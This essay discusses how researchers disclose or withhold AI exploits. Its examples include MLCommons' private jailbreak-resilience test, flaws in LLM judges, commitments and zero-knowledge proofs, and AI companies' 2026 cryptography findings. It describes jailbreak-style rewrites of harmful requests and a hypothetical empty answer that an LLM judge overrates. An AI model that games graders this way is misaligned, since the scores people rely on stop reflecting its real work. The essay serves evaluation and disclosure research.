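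The training argument is stronger, because a private file, unlike a canary string, protects the test even if developers don't cooperate. But the protection is incomplete, because the 264 original requests came from a set MLCommons had already published for practice. A model that had learned to refuse those requests in their plain form would look too safe before the attacks, which would make its resilience gap look too large. MLCommons plans to draw on its private set in later versions.

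Keeping the prompts secret also limited which models MLCommons tested. It left out commercial models that run only on their owners' computers, partly because it could not control whether the owners kept the prompts. The owners' terms of service might also have forbidden such testing. The results therefore don't cover the commercial versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

MLCommons held back each model's results by type of harm mainly because they weren't accurate enough. Child-safety experts had said such figures would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. MLCommons expects to publish them once it can attach a proper margin of error, which it can't yet do with 24 requests per category and judges that make many mistakes.

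### What readers can't check

*JailbreakBench* (2024), which introduces a benchmark with published attack prompts, argues that many earlier studies can't be reproduced, partly because the researchers withheld their prompts. Without the exploit, outsiders can't check the experiment for mistakes, find out how many failed attempts the researchers left out, or see whether the result depends on one particular set-up. They also can't test whether a fix works. Under MLCommons' policy, even the developers of the tested models learn only in general terms how a model failed.

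When MLCommons repeated published attacks, it could not always match the success rates in the original papers. Some papers had counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, and some had tested older, weaker models. MLCommons could discover this only because other researchers had published their attacks.

MLCommons also reported a flaw in its own set-up, which it noticed after the run. One of the eight tested models, a small Qwen model from Alibaba, had helped write the prompts for one attack, and MLCommons had used it again when choosing the settings for the attacks. The test may therefore have been unfairly hard on that model. MLCommons calculated that leaving out the affected attack would not change the model's grade. Outsiders would have had little chance of noticing the flaw, because the list of attacks is private.

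Readers can find another problem from the published figures alone. MLCommons compared its judges with human labels on a set of 859 answers. The judges missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. If p is the true share of harmful answers, judges with these error rates should flag a share of

0.836p + 0.379(1 − p)

This can't fall below 37.9%, whatever p is. Yet in the main test the judges flagged only 18.65% of the answers to rewritten requests, so their error rates there must have been different. Perhaps the 859 answers were unusually hard to judge, while the main test contained many plain refusals that any judge would get right. That would be reassuring, but only someone with the private records can find out how often the judges were wrong in the main test. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the percentages as precise, and they published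 the error rates needed to notice the discrepancy.

Heldt and colleagues faced the same conflict when they tested AI agents on unpublished software flaws. They released anonymised results and the analysis scripts, so anyone can recompute the numbers in their tables. They withheld the private software, exploits, repairs and agents' logs, and admit that this "limits independent re-execution".

Recomputing a table catches arithmetic errors, but it doesn't show whether the programs that scored the agents were sound. Heldt and colleagues reran 41 checks from one task, including on a version of the software designed not to work. Seven individual checks passed it, although a separate check rejected it. To look for similar gaps in the other tasks, readers have to request the controlled access that the researchers offer.

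Part of their reason for secrecy will no longer apply once the software's developers fix the flaws. MLCommons will keep its rewritten requests private at least until a later version uses the private question set, but it gives no date. It could publish each old set of attacks when a new one replaces it, as exam boards do with past papers. Outsiders could then check old results without spoiling the current test, though the risk of misuse would remain.

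### Commitments to a hidden file

A commitment is the cheapest substitute for publishing an exploit. The author puts the exploit and the results in a file, adds a long random number, and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code:

code = H(random number, file)

The author prints the code in the paper and keeps the file and the random number private. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to make a different file with the same code. When the author hands over the file and the random number, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the file is the original. The random number matters for exploits against LLM judges because some are only a few words long. Without it, someone could run likely phrases through the hash function until one matched the printed code.

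A commitment proves that the file existed when the author published the code and hasn't changed since, but not that its contents are true. An author could publish codes for ten files and later reveal only the one that turned out well. Printing the claim next to the code, along with the number of other exploits the author tried, makes this harder to hide.

Schwarz (2025) used a version of this in *Unvalidated Trust*, a study of weaknesses in language models. Schwarz gave the public the test procedure, the scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts, and let peer reviewers and the affected companies see the full transcripts. Those two groups were also offered a commitment so that auditors could later confirm that everyone had received the same data. Printing the commitment in the paper would have taken one line and given every other reader the same assurance.

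### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof can go further and show that the exploit works. The author writes a precise statement, such as "this program crashes on an input that I know", and turns it into a large mathematical problem that only someone with such an input can solve. The proof convinces a reader that the author has a solution without revealing it.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on using such proofs to show that software has flaws. One team built a tool, Cheesecloth, which by 2023 could produce proofs for known flaws, including Heartbleed, in old versions of real programs. To keep the proofs to a manageable size, the tool reveals some information about which parts of the program ran, which might give an attacker a hint.

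In 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support an estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break widely used cryptography, while keeping the method secret to prevent misuse. Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secrecy backfired. A proof like this can establish only the exact statement being proved. It doesn't show when anyone will build a large enough computer, and a bug in the program that defines the statement could allow a valid-looking proof of a false claim.

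Proofs about LLM judges are harder to write than proofs about ordinary programs, because a judge can have hundreds of billions of parameters and the proof has to cover the whole calculation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that solves a closely related problem. It lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from that model. This takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model normally, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). If a judge needed two seconds for each of AlpacaEval's 805 comparisons, the full set would take 27 minutes without proofs and 31 to 42 hours with them on the same computers. A laboratory could do that once, but only the company that holds a commercial judge's parameters could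 produce the proof for that judge.

Even with faster computers, a proof that a hidden text gets a high mark wouldn't show that the mark is undeserved, because good answers get high marks too. To prove that the mark is undeserved, the author has to define "undeserved" in a way that a program can check. This would be fairly easy for Zheng's null model, because no single text can be a good answer to 805 different questions. It is much harder for a writing style that a judge overrates, since someone has to read the answers to see that they are poor.

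### Demonstrations for a sceptic

An author can also let a sceptic choose the target. Perelman did this with BABEL when an interviewer picked the essay topic. A sceptic could also choose the judge or the questions. This guards against an exploit that works only in the author's own set-up, and it takes little time. Suppose a sceptic picks ten questions at random and the exploit wins on all ten. If its true success rate is s, the chance of this is s<sup>10</sup>, which is below 5% unless s is at least 74%. Ten wins are therefore enough to rule out a weak exploit, but not to measure a strong one's success rate accurately.

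The weak point of a demonstration is who controls the computer, since an author running the judge could fake the marks and a sceptic running it would see the exploit. A demonstration also convinces mainly the people who took part, because everyone else has to trust their report.

### Trusted reviewers and the bird-flu papers

Most authors who withhold an exploit rely on a reviewer they trust to examine it. A good reviewer can do nearly everything an outside scientist would do with a published exploit, including repeating the experiment and looking for mistakes. Readers still have to ask who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer saw, and whether the reviewer was free to publish criticism.

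One MLCommons member organisation has reviewed the attack code, but Maple and colleagues don't say which one. Members have a stake in such results. The paper has authors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia, and two of the eight tested models are Google's. There is no sign that this influenced the scores, but a named reviewer with no model in the test would be easier to trust. Reviewing the attack code also can't show whether the judges' verdicts were right.

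Biologists learned in 2011 and 2012 how much this approach depends on preparation. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu studies. In December 2011 the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that Science and Nature publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the details would get them privately.

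Nobody had a system for doing that. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's flu researchers qualified, and then keep the details from spreading to the rest. Fouchier had also described his work at a conference already. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full. In March, after reading revised versions and hearing more about the possible benefits for monitoring wild viruses, the advisory board changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

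A third of the board still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, so the reversal doesn't prove that the original advice was wrong. But the compromise failed largely because nobody could administer it. The private channel can be much simpler for a flaw in a grader. One competent laboratory can check an exploit against an LLM judge in a day, and if the exploit leaks, the damage is some false scores.

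### A worked example

Take the university researcher who found an empty answer that a popular LLM judge overrates. The following plan combines a commitment with a trusted reviewer, using invented figures:

| Day | What happens | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher writes a file with the exploit, the exact version of the judge and a prediction that the exploit will win at least 60% of comparisons | The commitment, the prediction, the benchmark's name and the general class of flaw |
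| 7 | An outside laboratory receives the file, checks it against the commitment and writes 200 new questions | Which laboratory is doing the test |
| 14 | The laboratory runs the judge on the exploit and, for comparison, on a plain "I don't know" | The exploit won 150 of 200 comparisons and the plain answer won 3 |
| 90 | The laboratory repeats the test on the repaired judge, and the researcher opens the file | The new score, the exploit and the random number that verifies the file |

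The exploit's win rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%. The plain answer's win rate is 1.5%, so the judge doesn't reward every empty answer.

The new questions protect readers from a mistake that an honest researcher could easily make. Suppose the researcher tried 20 versions of the exploit on the same 200 questions, and each version has a true win rate of 50%. Chance alone would usually lift the best score to about 57%. Reporting that score would overstate how well the exploit works, because the same version would probably win only about 50% of the time on new questions. Committing to one version before the laboratory writes its questions prevents this mistake.

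By day 14, people who use the benchmark know which scores to doubt and roughly how large the error can be. They still have to trust the laboratory. A second laboratory using its own questions would make the result more convincing but slightly increase the risk of a leak. The result applies only to one version of one judge. On day 90 the laboratory would also need to search for new exploits, as with the patched coding benchmarks.

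Under this plan, the researcher would lose some credit if another team published the same exploit on day 30. The commitment also helps here, because opening the file would prove that the researcher had the exploit first.

### Two announcements about cryptography

Late in 2026, AI companies announced two sets of cryptographic findings within a week. Anthropic published one in full, while Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the methods behind the other.

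The first set concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards use it because it should resist quantum computers. Anthropic gave its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November and published them on 30 November. CIRG published its verdict the same day in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

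Because the panel had the attack itself, the reviewers could improve it and work out how much computation it needed. Against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> operations on a quantum computer would be far too few. The attack matters theoretically because it means that enlarging these systems in a certain way would add less security than experts had believed. CIRG expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the reviewers concluded current data stays safe.

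In the second announcement, two days later, three US agencies said that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Their statement, quoted by Matishak and Martin in *Feds* (2026), said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), called them a "significant threat" and urged a faster move to new encryption on the most sensitive government networks (*US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, The Korea Herald, 2026). Both descriptions could be accurate if the danger is serious but some way off, though outsiders had no way to tell whether it was.

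Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then acted as a kind of trusted reviewer. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and "valid", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He also said it was unrelated to the lattice results, a point the American statements had left unclear. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

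On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly reported them to the US government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

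| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies published | The results in full | That the weaknesses exist |
| Who confirmed them in public | An outside panel, which gave its reasoning | US agencies and the NCSC, which gave only conclusions |
| What outsiders could work out | Which standards are affected and what an attack would cost | That the newest standards are safe from these weaknesses |
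| What stayed unknown | How far others will improve the attack | Which algorithms are affected, and whether they are weakened or broken |

The NCSC's word is good evidence that the discovery is real, since the agency has expert cryptographers and did not make the discovery itself. But it learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how the agency had checked the mathematics, so readers could not evaluate its reasoning. CIRG, by contrast, published an estimate that other cryptographers can dispute.

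The missing details left an "information vacuum" that filled with speculation, including fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Rumours that AI was close to cracking encryption had been circulating since the week before, so secrecy was not the only cause.

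There was still a good case for withholding the methods. Organisations can switch to the new encryption without knowing how someone would attack the old kind, and Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already uses it. An attacker with the method might be able to use it against everyone who hasn't switched. The case weakens with time, though. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, others probably will too, and according to the joint statement, American laboratories are not the only ones.

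Naming the affected algorithms would have ended much of the speculation, but it would also have told capable rivals where to look. The companies could have reduced the confusion at less risk by saying whether the weaknesses break anything outright. They could also have published a commitment to their findings, so that people could check, once the details come out, whether the companies had described the danger fairly in December. It would not have revealed when they made the discovery, because a commitment shows only that a file existed by a certain date.

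A demonstration may not be possible. Someone who can break a cipher completely can prove it by decrypting a message that a sceptic has chosen. If the discovery only makes an attack slightly easier, and the attack is still infeasible, there is nothing to demonstrate, and sceptics have to read the mathematics or trust someone who has.

CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. Anthropic had done some of this with the lattice papers, reporting that it found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers. Reports of failed attacks help defenders choose a replacement and give attackers little to copy. Researchers who attack graders rarely publish a list of the graders that resisted, though one would help a school or company choose a grader.
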